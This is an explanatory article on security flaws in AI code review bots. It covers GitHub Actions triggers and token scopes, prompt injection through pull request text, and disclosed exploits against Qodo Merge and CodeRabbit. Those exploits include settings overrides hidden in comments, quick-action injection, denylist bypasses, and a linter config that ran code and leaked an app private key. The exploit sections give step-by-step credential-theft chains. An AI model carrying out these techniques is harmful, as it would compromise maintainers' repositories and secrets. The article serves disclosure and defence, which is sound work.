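# Attacks on AI Code Review Bots Through Pull Requests and CI Permissions

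## What an AI review bot reads, runs and holds

An AI code review bot uses a language model to read a proposed change to a program and post comments on it. Many of these bots work on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, where a proposed change is called a pull request. (GitLab, a competing site, calls it a merge request.) A pull request consists of a title, a description, a set of changed files and a thread of comments, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A bot saves them time by summarising the change, pointing out likely mistakes and answering questions. Some bots also write corrections and commit them to the project.

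Anyone with an account can open a pull request on a public project, so the bot reads a lot of material from unvetted people. It also holds the credentials it needs to access a model and post. Anyone who can steer the bot, or a program running alongside it, gets some use of those credentials. Researchers were publishing demonstrations of this by 2024, and by spring 2026 Microsoft had observed attempts in public repositories.

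### A stranger opens a pull request

A stranger who wants to contribute to a project has no right to change its repository, which stores the project's files and their history. They instead make a fork (a personal copy), edit the files there and open a pull request, which asks the maintainers to accept the changes. GitHub sends the resulting events to the project's repository, not to the fork, according to its automation reference page, *Events that trigger workflows*. Anything that reacts to the pull request therefore runs on the project's side, with credentials that the project or its vendor supplied.

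### On the vendor's servers or on the project's runner

Some vendors host the bot and offer it as a GitHub App, an integration that maintainers install on their repositories and that comes with a fixed list of permissions. When a pull request opens, GitHub notifies the vendor's server. The server signs a request with the app's private key, receives a short-lived token for that customer's repositories, downloads the code, sends parts of it to a model and posts the answer. Anyone who has the private key can request a token for any repository that has the app, so one failure on the vendor's side can reach every customer, as researchers demonstrated against the hosted bot CodeRabbit.

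The other way is to run the bot inside the project's own continuous integration (CI), the automation that runs tests, builds and checks in response to events in the repository. GitHub's CI service, GitHub Actions, reads workflow files in the repository that list the jobs to run, the events that start them and the permissions they get. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, which is usually a virtual machine that GitHub discards afterwards and sometimes a computer that the project maintains.

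A review bot of this kind is an action, a packaged step in such a job. According to Microsoft, Anthropic's Claude Code Action parses the event, fetches the text of the issue or pull request, builds a prompt and passes it to the Claude model along with a set of tools. The same runner may also hold the repository's contents, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys for other companies' services. Projects store such credentials with GitHub as secrets, and workflows commonly pass them to a program as environment variables, which are named values the program can look up.

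An attack on an action reaches one project's secrets at a time. Those secrets can be more valuable than any a hosted app would have held for that project, because the runner may hold release credentials that the project never gave to the review vendor. The attack is also easier to prepare when the repository is public, because the attacker can read the workflow files to learn which events start the bot, which tools it has and where its output goes. If many projects copy the same sample workflow from a vendor's documentation, they all inherit any weakness in it, although the attacker still has to target each one separately.

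Some bots can run either as an action or as a GitHub App. In *Careful Where You Code*, Amiet (2024) examined one of them, the open-source review bot PR-Agent, and found that the credential at risk was the job's temporary token if the project ran the bot as an action, or the app's own authentication token if it ran as a GitHub App. On GitLab, PR-Agent uses an access token with an assigned role, and anything the bot posts has that role's authority.

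### Which event starts the job

For a bot that runs as an action, the events named in the workflow file settle most of what a stranger can reach.

The `pull_request` event runs the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, a trial merge of the contributor's changes with the project's code, so a contributor from a fork can rewrite the workflow itself. According to GitHub's guide *Securely using pull_request_target*, the platform compensates by giving the job a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN (the temporary credential that GitHub issues to every job) and no other secrets, and a maintainer may have to approve the run if the contributor is new. Workflow authors typically cannot restore write access for forks, according to GitHub's instructions for the token.

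These limits also stop most review bots from working, because the job gets neither the model provider's secret API key nor the write token it needs to post a review. A bot that runs on `pull_request` will review branches that team members push to the project's own repository but will fail on pull requests from forks. Maintainers who also want the bot to review strangers' contributions have to use an event that comes with secrets.

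One candidate is `pull_request_target`. It responds to the same activity, but GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, the main line of its code. GitHub has done this in every case since the change announced in its *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). The contributor cannot alter that file, so GitHub supplies the secrets and a token with write access. The trigger is meant for housekeeping, such as labeling pull requests from forks.

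*De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, a Python Software Foundation post by Fiedler and Larson (2026), describes how maintainers undo the protection by having the workflow fetch and run the contributor's code, usually to test it. The code then runs with the project's credentials. This pattern is called a "pwn request". GitHub (2026) has since made its standard checkout step refuse the common forms of it. In *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), GitHub also set a date for blocking the `pull_request_target` event in public repositories that do not explicitly allow it.

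An `issue_comment` workflow starts when someone comments on an issue (a bug report or request) or in the conversation under a pull request. It suits bots that wait for a typed command. IssueOps' *Workflow security*, a guide to running repository chores from issues, notes that the workflow file again comes from the default branch, so a pull request cannot change it. The job again has the token and the secrets. Anyone who can comment can start it unless the workflow checks who wrote the comment.

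In April 2026, an attacker compromised elementary-data, a Python package, without relying on a language model. According to Fiedler and Larson, the project's workflow pasted the text of each comment into a shell script, and one crafted comment ran as a command with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and tag a new release, which the project's automated release process built and uploaded to PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

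Two comments on the same pull request can start jobs with very different levels of access, depending on where they are posted. A comment on a specific line of the changed code triggers a separate event, `pull_request_review_comment`, which GitHub restricts for forks in the same way as `pull_request`.

The `issues` event starts a workflow when someone opens or edits an issue. No pull request is involved, but the agents that review pull requests often sort incoming issues too, and the job has access to secrets. The table covers public repositories as of November 2026 and assumes that any pull request comes from a fork.

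| Event | Workflow file that runs | Can an outsider start it? | Secrets present? | GITHUB_TOKEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | The pull request's merged version | Yes, though a newcomer may need approval | No | Read-only |
| `pull_request_target` | The default branch's | Yes, subject to the default block due on December 2, 2026 | Yes | Can be writable |
| `issue_comment` | The default branch's | Yes, by commenting | Yes | Can be writable |
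| `issues` | The default branch's | Yes, by opening an issue | Yes | Can be writable |

### What the token permits

GitHub creates a new GITHUB_TOKEN at the start of each job. According to GitHub's documentation, the token works only on the repository that contains the workflow and expires when the job finishes. This short life gives limited protection, because an attacker's server can automatically use a stolen token while the job is still running. Amiet built a demonstration that did this. The project's other secrets tend to last much longer. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, says in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* that CI systems often use long-lived credentials for cloud providers and package registries.

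Permissions come in separate scopes, each of which a workflow can set to read, write or none. Five names matter for review bots:

- `contents` covers the repository's files and releases. A token with write access can add, change or delete files and publish a release.
- `pull-requests` covers pull requests and their reviews. A bot needs write access here to post a review.
- `issues` does the same for issues, including their comments and labels.
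- `actions` covers workflow runs. With write access, a program can start any workflow that the maintainers have set up for manual starts.
- `workflows` covers changes to the workflow files themselves. A token that can write to `contents` still cannot touch those files without it. The scopes that GitHub lists for GITHUB_TOKEN do not include this one, so it matters mainly for GitHub Apps and for tokens that people create by hand.

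Write access to both `contents` and `actions` is more dangerous than either alone. To prevent workflow loops, GitHub doesn't start workflows in response to most events that a job causes with its own GITHUB_TOKEN, but it makes an exception for manual starts. An attacker with both permissions can change a build script without editing any workflow file, then start the release workflow, which runs the altered script on a runner that also handles the release credentials.

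If a workflow file names any scope, GitHub sets every scope the file omits to `none`. If the file has no permissions block, the repository's default applies. Until February 2023, new repositories started with a token that could read and write. According to an older GitHub table, the permissive setting gave the token write access to `contents`, `issues`, `pull-requests` and `actions`, while the restricted setting let it do little more than read the code. GitHub then made read-only the default for new organisations and new personal repositories but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). New repositories in an organisation inherit its setting, so a repository created today can still start out permissive if the organisation predates the change and nobody has revised its settings.

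In its documentation for the code scanner CodeQL, GitHub therefore recommends setting permissions explicitly in every workflow, even where the default is read-only. For example, Amiet found a project whose maintainers had left out the permissions block that appeared in PR-Agent's sample workflow, possibly to grant less access. Because the repository dated from before 2023, the bot's token could write to almost everything, including `actions`, which the sample would have withheld.

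### Why the model cannot keep instructions and material apart

Once the job starts, the bot assembles a prompt, typically from the vendor's standing instructions, perhaps some of the maintainers' preferences, and then the pull request's title, description, comments and changed lines. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The simplest case is a sentence in the pull request's description that asks the bot to do something other than review.

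Ordinary software can reliably prevent this kind of problem. The workflow at elementary-data was unsafe because it pasted a comment into a script. If it had passed the comment as a variable, the shell would have treated every character as data. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because its whole input is one sequence of word fragments that includes both the vendor's instructions and the stranger's description. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some labels more weight, but the labels are also part of the input, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

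Instructions are even harder to separate from data in code review, because the material under review is full of legitimate instructions. Source files contain notes about what programmers should change or leave alone, documentation includes setup commands, and test data may contain almost anything. A good reviewer considers some of this material. For example, a note explaining why a function must keep its odd behaviour helps the reviewer judge whether a change to that function is sound. A model told to ignore everything phrased as an instruction would miss such evidence. A more nuanced order leaves the model to judge each case, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement through the text of the pull request.

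Instructions to the model still help somewhat. Microsoft advises maintainers to use the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to list every input the agent may read, declare them all untrusted, and tell the agent to refuse anything outside its one task. It presents this as a layer that blocks simple exploits and makes the agent more predictable, for use alongside limits on tokens and tools. That seems right, because a defence that works most of the time is weak when an attacker can freely open more pull requests.

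GitHub tells authors who use `pull_request_target` that a stranger's code must only ever be "inspected as data and never executed". This rule is clear for a test runner or a labelling script. But a review bot can follow it, running none of the contributor's code, and still act on the contributor's instructions, because it reads them when it inspects the text.

### Text, source code and configuration files

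Planted text is only one of three carriers, and the other two do not require anyone to fool a model.

The text a review bot reads includes titles, descriptions, comments, issues, commit messages, and code comments in any source files the model reads. Instructions in this text have an effect only if the model follows them, and the damage then depends on which tools and credentials the model can access. Human readers may never see these instructions. Microsoft found an issue whose author had put instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display but which remains in the raw text the model receives.

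A contributor's code becomes dangerous when a job runs it, which happens when the job builds the project, installs its dependencies or starts its tests. Downloading the files onto a runner is harmless by itself. A review agent with command-line access can execute the code on its own by running the test suite to improve its review.

Configuration files are the least obvious way for a pull request to carry an attack. Many review bots run static analysers, such as linters, which check source code for faults by rule and commonly read settings from a file in the folder they are checking. For some analysers, those settings can name an extension to load or a command to run. A contributor's settings file can therefore make the bot run code even when the maintainer believes it only checks code. GitHub lists configuration files alongside build scripts and dependencies as things that can run an attacker's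 commands, and warns that this "does not require an obvious build step".

Coding agents have configuration files, some of which set which tools the agent may use without asking. Others contain plain-language guidance about the project, which the agent may trust more than a comment. If the job starts the agent inside a copy of the contributor's branch, all of these files come from the contributor.

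Maintainers can block hostile code by not running it, and hostile settings by loading the configuration from the default branch. But to do its job, the bot has to read text that may be hostile, so maintainers also have to limit what it holds and where it can send data.

The bot's review can leak any credential in the model's input. The bot posts the review under the pull request, where anyone, including the contributor, can read it if the project is public. Microsoft lists other ways a credential can leak, including a web request to a server the attacker controls and the job's log, if the workflow records the agent's full output. GitHub masks credentials whose format it recognises, but the masking works only if the bot prints them unaltered.

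## How Qodo Merge's settings could be changed from a pull request

Users control PR-Agent by writing comments that begin with a command, such as `/ask` followed by a question, and the bot replies in the same thread. In the summer of 2024, Amiet, a researcher at the security company Kudelski Security, found two ways for outsiders to abuse this. First, a comment could change the bot's settings so that it sent its credentials to an attacker's server. Second, a carefully worded question could make the bot post commands that GitLab then ran with the bot's permissions. Amiet tested both attacks on version 0.23 and published them on August 29, 2024. In 2025, he bypassed two of the vendor's fixes and twice obtained an administrator key to the vendor's cloud account.

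CodiumAI, the company that made PR-Agent, renamed itself Qodo in autumn 2024 and renamed the bot Qodo Merge. It offered a hosted version called Qodo Merge Pro. According to PR-Agent's README file, Qodo has since donated the open-source program to its community, which maintains it under the original name.

### Commands posted in the bot's name

GitLab users can act on a merge request with a quick action, a comment line that starts with a slash and names the action. GitLab performs the action if the commenter has permission. PR-Agent posts its answers as ordinary comments, and its access token needs at least the Reporter role to do so. The risk is greater if a project has given that token the Developer or Maintainer role, because those roles permit more actions.

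When someone used `/ask`, PR-Agent inserted the question directly into its prompt for the model. Amiet worded a question so that the model answered with a GitLab quick action, which GitLab ran when the bot posted the answer. People outside a public project can comment on its merge requests, so an outsider could run quick actions with the bot's permissions.

In this way Amiet could retitle, close, lock or approve a merge request, assign people to it, and change its target branch. In projects that require a certain number of approvals before a merge, the bot could supply one of them, though someone with merge rights would still have to complete the merge.

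Amiet could not make the bot merge anything. GitLab runs the merge quick action only if the request that delivers the comment also includes, in a separate field, the hash (a unique fingerprint) of the newest commit on the contributor's branch. GitLab's web page fills in that field when a person clicks the merge button. PR-Agent never sends it, and an attacker who controls only the wording of a comment can't add a field to the request. The approve action doesn't require the hash, and PR-Agent itself did nothing to stop either command.

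In *AI Meets Git*, a talk at the 38C3 hacker conference in Hamburg, Amiet (2024) reported that the flaws were still unfixed on December 29. Qodo then published a statement listing its fixes. One of them prevents an answer to `/ask` from starting with a slash. Ordinary code enforces this rule after the model has finished, so it holds even if a question has misled the model. An outsider may still be able to influence what the bot writes, which Amiet had expected because the feature only works if the question is in the prompt.

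Qodo also wrote that one of the attacks worked only with OpenAI's GPT-4, while the bot had used Claude by default for more than three months. Qodo must have meant the attack using quick actions, since the attack on the settings didn't depend on a model's answer. Even for quick actions, this is limited reassurance, because projects choose their own model and other wordings might still work on a model where one failed.

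### A comment that redirected the credentials

PR-Agent reads its settings from one file and its credentials from another. While testing a command that updates a project's changelog, Amiet noticed that people could also pass settings in a comment. If the comment included a setting's name with a new value, PR-Agent changed that setting. This was useful for adjusting a single command, but it worked for every setting.

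Some of those settings held the web addresses of the services that the bot connects to, so the attack took a single comment. The attacker asked an innocent question and added a setting that replaced GitHub's address with that of the attacker's own server. PR-Agent then authenticated to that server with its token, as it would to GitHub, and the attacker could read the token from the request. Amiet put the setting inside an HTML comment, so people who read the thread saw only the question.

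PR-Agent's own code found the setting and applied it, so an attacker didn't have to fool the model. A more resistant model or a stricter system prompt would not have helped.

The same method worked for GitLab access tokens and for keys to OpenAI's models. An attacker could use a stolen OpenAI key immediately. If the project bought its access through Microsoft's Azure cloud, the attacker also had to guess the address of the project's Azure service. Amiet thought other credentials, such as those for Bitbucket, were probably exposed too, but he didn't test them.

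For a GitLab project, losing the token was worse than having the bot post quick actions, because an attacker with the token could write their own requests and include the field that the bot leaves out. If the token's role allowed merging, the attacker could presumably merge too.

### The sample workflow that projects copied

On GitHub, what an attacker could do with a stolen token depended on the workflow that ran the bot. CodiumAI's *GitHub*, an early version of the vendor's installation guide, gave maintainers a workflow file to paste into their repository. The workflow started the bot whenever someone opened a pull request or commented. Its only condition excluded comments by other bots, so a human commenter didn't have to belong to the project. It gave the bot's token write access to `issues`, `pull-requests` and `contents`.

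Any commenter could therefore use the flaw to get a token that could change the project's files or replace the downloads attached to its releases. Reviewing code doesn't require that much access. The same guide told people who ran PR-Agent as their own GitHub App to grant it read-only access to `contents`.

The sample also ran PR-Agent from the main branch of its repository, so each job used the vendor's latest code, including any bad changes. In mid-August 2024 a commit stopped Amiet's demonstration from working, apparently as a side effect of unrelated work, but by November 8 the demonstration worked again on the latest code. Projects that used the sample had gained some protection and then lost it without changing their own files.

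Projects that stayed on version 0.23 or earlier still had the flaw. Pinning Qodo Merge to a specific version was also difficult because, according to Amiet's slides, the vendor's first instructions didn't work and the replacement instructions always fetched the latest version.

A GitHub search found more than 150 projects that ran PR-Agent as an action. Amiet's sample of affected repositories included Tyk (10,000 GitHub stars), the self-driving software Autoware, and a repository of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He contacted several of the affected projects on December 15, 2024.

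In March 2026, long after these findings, Qodo's installation guide, *Github*, still offered the sample workflow with the comment trigger, write access to `contents` and a reference to the main branch. By then the guide also explained how to pin the version, including by the container image's digest.

PR-Agent's June 2026 README has a shorter sample workflow without the comment trigger, so a stranger's comment no longer starts the bot. The sample still follows the main branch and has no permissions block, so the repository's default permissions apply when a team member opens a pull request from one of the project's own branches.

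### From the bot's token to a publishing password

Amiet used freeverseio/laos, a blockchain project, to show what an attacker could do with a stolen token. One of the project's workflows built the software and published it on Docker Hub, a public index of packaged programs known as images, using credentials stored as GitHub secrets. The bot's token didn't give access to those secrets or permission to edit workflow files to extract them. But anyone with write access to the repository could change what ran during the build, which took place on the same runner just before the workflow logged in to Docker Hub.

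Laos is the project whose maintainers had left out the sample's permissions block, so the bot's token could also write to `actions`. The attack then took five steps:

1. The attacker comments on a pull request and includes a setting that points the bot at the attacker's server.
2. The bot connects and presents its GITHUB_TOKEN. While the bot waits for a reply, the server uses the token to replace a build script in the repository.
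3. The server also starts the publishing workflow, which the maintainers had set up for manual starts.
4. The new build script alters the runner so that it mistakes the attacker's server for Docker Hub.
5. The login step sends the Docker Hub credentials to the attacker.

With those credentials, an attacker could publish malicious images under the project's name. Amiet demonstrated this on a simplified version of the workflow that used a Python build step instead of the project's Rust one. He judged the original vulnerable to the same attack because a Rust project can also include a script that runs during the build.

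Write access to `actions` made the attack easier, but some projects would be vulnerable without it. If a project publishes releases on a schedule, the attacker can post the comment shortly before a scheduled run, change the build script and wait for the run to start. The permissions in the vendor's sample were enough for this.

### Sixteen forbidden names and two ways round them

Amiet first contacted CodiumAI in mid-July 2024. He says that the main developer referred him to the person in charge of security, and that nobody answered his later messages before he published. In a statement, Qodo said it had replied to his first report by email right away, but conceded that it should have persisted.

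Qodo's statement also plays down the findings. On a public project, an attacker only needed to be able to comment, but Qodo says the attacker needed specific access to a repository that used the bot. Qodo also says that some of the attacks relied on outdated versions or configurations, although Amiet's slides list version 0.25 and the main branch among those on which his demonstration worked. Its claim that enterprise customers were exposed only to their own staff is better supported, since Amiet had similarly described the risk to private projects as coming from rogue members and employees.

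Qodo added a denylist to stop comments from changing sensitive settings. It blocked sixteen setting names, including those for server addresses, access tokens, private keys and automatic approval (Amiet, 2026, *How We Exploited Qodo*). Amiet had suggested a denylist in his first report. Qodo's version blocked his original comment, but he soon found a way around it through the library that PR-Agent used to manage its settings.

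That library, Dynaconf, stores names and values, but it first processes any value that starts with certain markers. One marker turns the text into a group of settings. Another evaluates a template, a small expression that can do arithmetic or read other settings. A third fills placeholders with information from the running program. These features can save work for a developer who writes the configuration, but PR-Agent was passing Dynaconf values from strangers' comments.

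Amiet's first bypass used a comment that replaced the entire group of GitHub settings with a value that Dynaconf expanded into a new group containing his server's address. The denylist missed the address setting because it matched names in the form people normally used in comments, and the setting never appeared in that form. Another setting in the same comment copied the bot's token into the new group, so the bot still had a credential to send.

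Qodo responded by forbidding the name Amiet had used to copy the token. For the second bypass, he copied the token inside a template expression, which changed the bot's settings object directly. The comment contained none of the forbidden names, and the attack worked again.

Both bypasses worked because the denylist was applied to the text of the comment, but Dynaconf could turn that text into settings the list didn't cover. Adding names to the list would not have fixed this, because an attacker could always find another expression with the same effect.

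Amiet used the templates only to redirect a token, but they may have allowed more. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Dynaconf package* (2026) warns that Dynaconf evaluates templates without a sandbox, so anyone who can influence a program's configuration may be able to run commands on the machine. The flaw received its own identifier, CVE-2026-33154, in March 2026.

### An administrator key in the hosted version

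Amiet reported the second bypass and, a few days later, noticed that Qodo also ran a hosted version. Qodo Merge Pro was a GitHub App with more than 15,000 installs at the time of his 2026 account, each covering one or more repositories. It asked customers for these permissions:

- write access to `contents`, `discussions`, `issues` and `pull_requests`
- read access to `actions`, `checks` and `metadata`

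An attacker who controlled the app could therefore read customers' private code and change their files.

Customers could configure the bot with a settings file in their repository. If they commented `/config`, the bot replied with its current settings. To keep credentials out of the reply, the code left out settings with certain names, including names containing words such as "key", "secret" or "token".

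Amiet combined the two features. In a settings file, he put a placeholder in a harmless setting that holds extra instructions for the changelog command. When Dynaconf loaded the file, it replaced the placeholder with all the server program's environment variables. He then asked the bot for its settings, and it posted the variables in a comment. The filter didn't catch the credentials because they were in a setting with an innocuous name. Like the attack with the redirected token, this one didn't involve persuading a model.

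The variables included a key to Qodo's cloud account at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amiet used the key to check its permissions and found that it belonged to a user named Administrator, with full rights over the account. Someone with such a key can read stored credentials, start and delete servers, and run up charges. Amiet argued that the key would also have let an attacker reach customers' repositories, but Qodo later disputed this.

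He reported this in April 2025. Qodo acknowledged the problem and pushed a fix the next day, and the open-source program received it in version 0.29 on May 17. The fix disabled Dynaconf's dynamic values, so the library now treats templates in comments and settings files as plain text.

Turning off dynamic values also removed the cause of the earlier bypasses. The denylist works only if a comment changes just the settings it names, which was not guaranteed while dynamic values were on. The list must still be complete, because a comment can change any sensitive setting that Qodo's developers forgot to include.

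### Code on the production server

A few months later, while writing up the case, Amiet went back to Dynaconf's documentation and found another feature that Qodo had left on. A Dynaconf settings file can make the library load other files, and the library runs any that are Python programs. Turning off dynamic values didn't affect this, because the instruction to load a file doesn't depend on the markers. A customer's settings file could therefore make Qodo's server run any Python program already on its disk.

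Amiet still had to get his own program onto that disk. Qodo Merge Pro had recently added a `/help_docs` command that answers questions using a project's documentation. To answer, the server downloaded the documentation repository into a temporary folder with a random name, read it and deleted the folder. The customer's settings file determined which repository the server downloaded.

Amiet set up three repositories. The first had a settings file that set Dynaconf to load a Python program, with a wildcard in the path to get around the random folder name. The second pointed the documentation command at the third, which held the program and 100,000 tiny text files. The text files slowed the server down, which delayed the folder's deletion by a few seconds. Amiet asked a documentation question in the second repository, waited about five seconds and reopened a pull request in the first, which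 made the bot reload its settings. On his second try, the server ran his program.

Amiet did not need to involve any other customer, because he owned all three repositories and had installed the app on the first two, as any customer could. His program sent him the server's environment variables, which contained the same AWS key as in April. Qodo had fixed the flaw that exposed the key but had not replaced the key, which still had administrator rights. If anyone else had copied it before the April fix, they could have kept using it for months.

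Amiet reported this in September 2025, and by October Qodo had fixed it and replaced the key. The program now uses Qodo's own loader, which supports the ordinary settings but blocks the loading of additional files and several other risky features. This fix is broader than the earlier ones because it limits what a settings file can do.

Qodo's *pr_agent_accepted_suggestions*, a log of review suggestions that its developers accepted, describes a weakness in an intermediate version of the repair. On older versions of Dynaconf, the program silently loaded repository settings without some of the new protections. After a review suggestion identified this on October 21, 2025, the developers added a warning to the program's log. They added the restricted loader in a later change.

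### Qodo's account of the key

After the September report, Qodo told Amiet that the key belonged to a development-only environment that held no customer data. Amiet replied with a list of the servers and stored credentials visible with the key. Several had "prod" in their names, which suggested to him that development and production overlapped. Qodo said those names were mistakes.

Outsiders can't settle this from the names alone. It seems odd that a production server would hold the administrator key to a development account, and if Qodo's description is right, that was a separate mistake.

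The dispute affects how serious the April leak was, because Amiet obtained only the key then. It matters much less for September because, as he pointed out, he could run programs on the production server, which had to have access to customers' repositories to do its job. An attacker could have read and changed those repositories without using the AWS key.

Qodo's *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure* confirms that a researcher could have run code through Qodo's Git integration and had reached sensitive credentials. The statement is undated but appears to concern the September report. Qodo had found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw or that customer data had leaked, but it was still investigating. It had hired an outside security firm to check the fixes and was recruiting full-time security staff.

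## How a linter's configuration file gave control of CodeRabbit's server

CodeRabbit is a hosted review bot from a company of the same name, and customers install it as a GitHub App. After Amiet's December 2024 talk on Qodo Merge, someone asked him whether he had also looked at CodeRabbit. Within about a month, he had run his own program on CodeRabbit's production server and obtained the private key of its GitHub App. He published the details in August 2025 in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025).

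He did it with a pull request to his own repository, using a linter's configuration file. As with the settings files he used against Qodo, he didn't have to deceive a language model.

### A settings file that loads a program

CodeRabbit reviews submitted code with a model and dozens of static analysers. In early 2025 the analysers came with the paid Pro plan, which anyone could try for 14 days and open-source projects got for free. CodeRabbit ran an analyser if the customer's settings enabled it, the pull request contained files of the right type, and the change was large enough. It let each analyser read its configuration file from the repository.

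Amiet searched the list of supported tools for one whose settings could make it run code, and he found RuboCop, which checks programs written in Ruby. Teams can write extra checks in Ruby to enforce their own rules. The configuration file can name Ruby files for RuboCop to load, according to the *Extensions* page of its manual, and loading a Ruby file runs the code in it.

This documented feature does little harm on a developer's own computer, since the developer could run the same file directly. On a review server, a customer or contributor supplies the configuration, but the computer belongs to the vendor.

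The attack took four steps:

1. Amiet signed up for the free trial, created a private repository and gave the app access to it.
2. He opened a pull request with three files: a RuboCop configuration file, the Ruby extension that it named, and another Ruby file long enough to trigger the analysis.
3. CodeRabbit found the configuration file and passed it to RuboCop, which loaded the extension.
4. The extension collected the server's environment variables and sent them to a machine that Amiet controlled.

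CodeRabbit already had a sandbox for its analysers, but RuboCop wasn't running in it. *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs* (Giannini and Gill, 2025) describes the intended design, in which untrusted tools run as restricted processes in a "jail" within each cloud machine. (Gill is CodeRabbit's chief executive, and Giannini manages products at Google, whose cloud service hosts the bot.) The variables that Amiet received included the name of a restricted user but gave the administrator's home folder as RuboCop's, so RuboCop was probably running with administrator rights.

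While the server was running Amiet's extension, CodeRabbit's model was reviewing the same pull request. It posted a comment that correctly warned of a critical security risk. The warning had no effect on the attack because the review was advice to a developer about whether to merge the code, and CodeRabbit had not connected it to the part of the system that started the analysers.

The warning would probably have come too late anyway. In the current version, CodeRabbit gives the analysers' findings to the model as hints, so the analysers have to run before the model does.

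### What the server's environment contained

RuboCop didn't need any credentials to check Ruby code. It had them because a program normally inherits the environment variables of whatever program starts it. There were so many that Amiet needed a few minutes to work out what he had. They included:

- keys to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, with separate keys for free, trial, open-source and paying customers
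- the GitHub App's private key, its identifiers and its client secret
- a GitLab access token
- credentials for Jira, an issue tracker
- the address, user name and password of a PostgreSQL database
- an encryption password and the salt (extra random data) that went with it
- keys to outside services for notifications, search, proofreading and logging of model calls

Some of these were more useful to an attacker who could run code on the server. For example, the database was on CodeRabbit's internal network, so its password alone might not have helped an outsider, but a program on the server could have connected to it.

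A program outside the jail could perhaps also have read code from other customers' reviews on the same machine, without using any of the stolen keys. Giannini and Gill write that each cloud machine handled up to eight reviews at a time and kept the repositories in memory. Amiet's variables from January show similar settings, but he didn't report testing for this access.

### From one private key to every installation

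The GitHub App's private key was the worst loss. An app uses this key to sign a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short-lived statement of the app's identity, and GitHub checks the signature with the matching public key. According to GitHub, the app can then look up the identifier of any of its installations, including by user or organisation name, and request an access token for that installation. Unless the app requests narrower access, the token covers every repository in the installation and has all of the app's permissions.

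To get one company's code, an attacker with a copy of the key would have needed only the company's name on GitHub. Some organisations allow access only from approved network addresses, and CodeRabbit tells these customers to approve its own addresses. To get into those organisations, an attacker would have had to send the requests from CodeRabbit's server, which they could do for as long as they could run code there.

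Amiet writes that an access token is valid for at most ten minutes, but GitHub's documentation gives its lifetime as one hour. The ten-minute limit applies to the JWT, according to GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*. Amiet's script sets that limit on the JWT, so he probably confused the two. The difference hardly matters to someone who has the private key, because they can keep requesting new tokens. The key has no expiry date and works until the app's owner deletes it.

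At the time, CodeRabbit's app had these permissions:

- write access to `contents`, `issues`, `pull_requests` and `statuses`
- read access to `actions`, `checks`, `discussions`, `members` and `metadata`

An attacker could therefore have copied private code, pushed commits, rewritten a project's history and replaced the downloads attached to its releases. Forbidding direct pushes to a project's main branch would have partly protected that branch, but not the downloads. With write access to `statuses`, the attacker could also have marked a commit as having passed a check.

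The app couldn't edit workflow files, because it had no write access to `workflows`. An attacker could still have changed a build script that an existing workflow runs, as in Amiet's laos demonstration.

Amiet's headline figure of write access to one million repositories is probably too high. It comes from CodeRabbit's website, and he notes that it likely includes repositories on GitLab and on customers' own servers, which a GitHub App key can't access. The figure of more than 80,000 installations on GitHub is more reliable. Each installation covers at least one repository, and some cover all of an organisation's repositories, but Amiet didn't count the repositories. The stolen GitLab token may have given access to some of the repositories outside GitHub, though he doesn't report trying it.

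### What Amiet tested and where he stopped

Amiet showed that he could run code on the production server and read its credentials. He then listed a few folders and opened a couple of files to confirm where he was. He found the built application but not its original source code, and stopped there to avoid disrupting the service.

Amiet used the private key to run a script on a couple of installations and check that the method worked. Covering them all would have taken thousands of requests in CodeRabbit's name, and GitHub might have cut off the real bot for exceeding its quota. CodeRabbit also used the bot on its own code, so Amiet looked up the company's installation and listed its private repositories. He explains how someone could then copy them, but he doesn't say that he did.

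Everything beyond this was a possibility he inferred from the permissions. He does not report changing any customer's code or releases, or connecting to the database.

### Twelve hours or six days

Amiet reported the flaw on January 24, 2025, and CodeRabbit acknowledged it the same day. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), within one hour the company had confirmed the flaw and disabled RuboCop, within three hours it had replaced the relevant credentials, and within twelve it had deployed a version that ran RuboCop in the sandbox.

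In Amiet's timeline, CodeRabbit confirmed the fix on January 30. This is compatible with CodeRabbit's account of when it deployed the fix, because Amiet gives the date he heard about it. His article opens with a similar description of the response but attributes it to CodeRabbit, so it doesn't independently confirm the hours CodeRabbit reported.

CodeRabbit sensibly disabled RuboCop before replacing its credentials, so that nobody could use the same flaw to collect the new ones. It replaced the credentials without waiting for the permanent fix, which limited how long a stolen copy would work. Qodo, by contrast, left its leaked administrator key in use for months.

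CodeRabbit also checked its other services and found that RuboCop was the only tool running outside the sandbox. It added automatic checks that stop its engineers from deploying a tool that way again.

It's harder to know whether someone else had found the flaw before Amiet. CodeRabbit says at the top of its statement that no customer data was accessed, but further down it says only that an investigation found no evidence of access. It doesn't explain which records it examined or how long RuboCop had been running outside the sandbox. An attacker's requests to GitHub could also have been hard to distinguish from the bot's, since the bot downloads customers' code all day.

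A CodeRabbit employee wrote on the forum Hacker News that the flaw had affected no customer data. Readers asked how the company could know, and one asked whether it had worked with GitHub to check every use of the key. It seems that CodeRabbit has no evidence of earlier misuse but hasn't published enough for anyone else to rule it out.

CodeRabbit published its statement on August 19, 2025, the same day as Amiet's article and nearly seven months after his report. In April, Giannini and Gill had presented the bot's architecture as a blueprint for other developers. Their post names RuboCop and the JavaScript linter ESLint as examples of analysers that need a sandbox because they accept untrusted plugins, but it doesn't mention that RuboCop had been running without one in January.

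The flaw has no CVE number, according to BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories*. Customers who rely on public vulnerability records wouldn't have learned of it from them. If they had known while the events were recent, they could have searched their repositories for unexpected commits.

### Keeping the key away from the server

Moving RuboCop into the sandbox blocked the route Amiet had used, but it doesn't explain why the app's private key was available to a program that reviews code.

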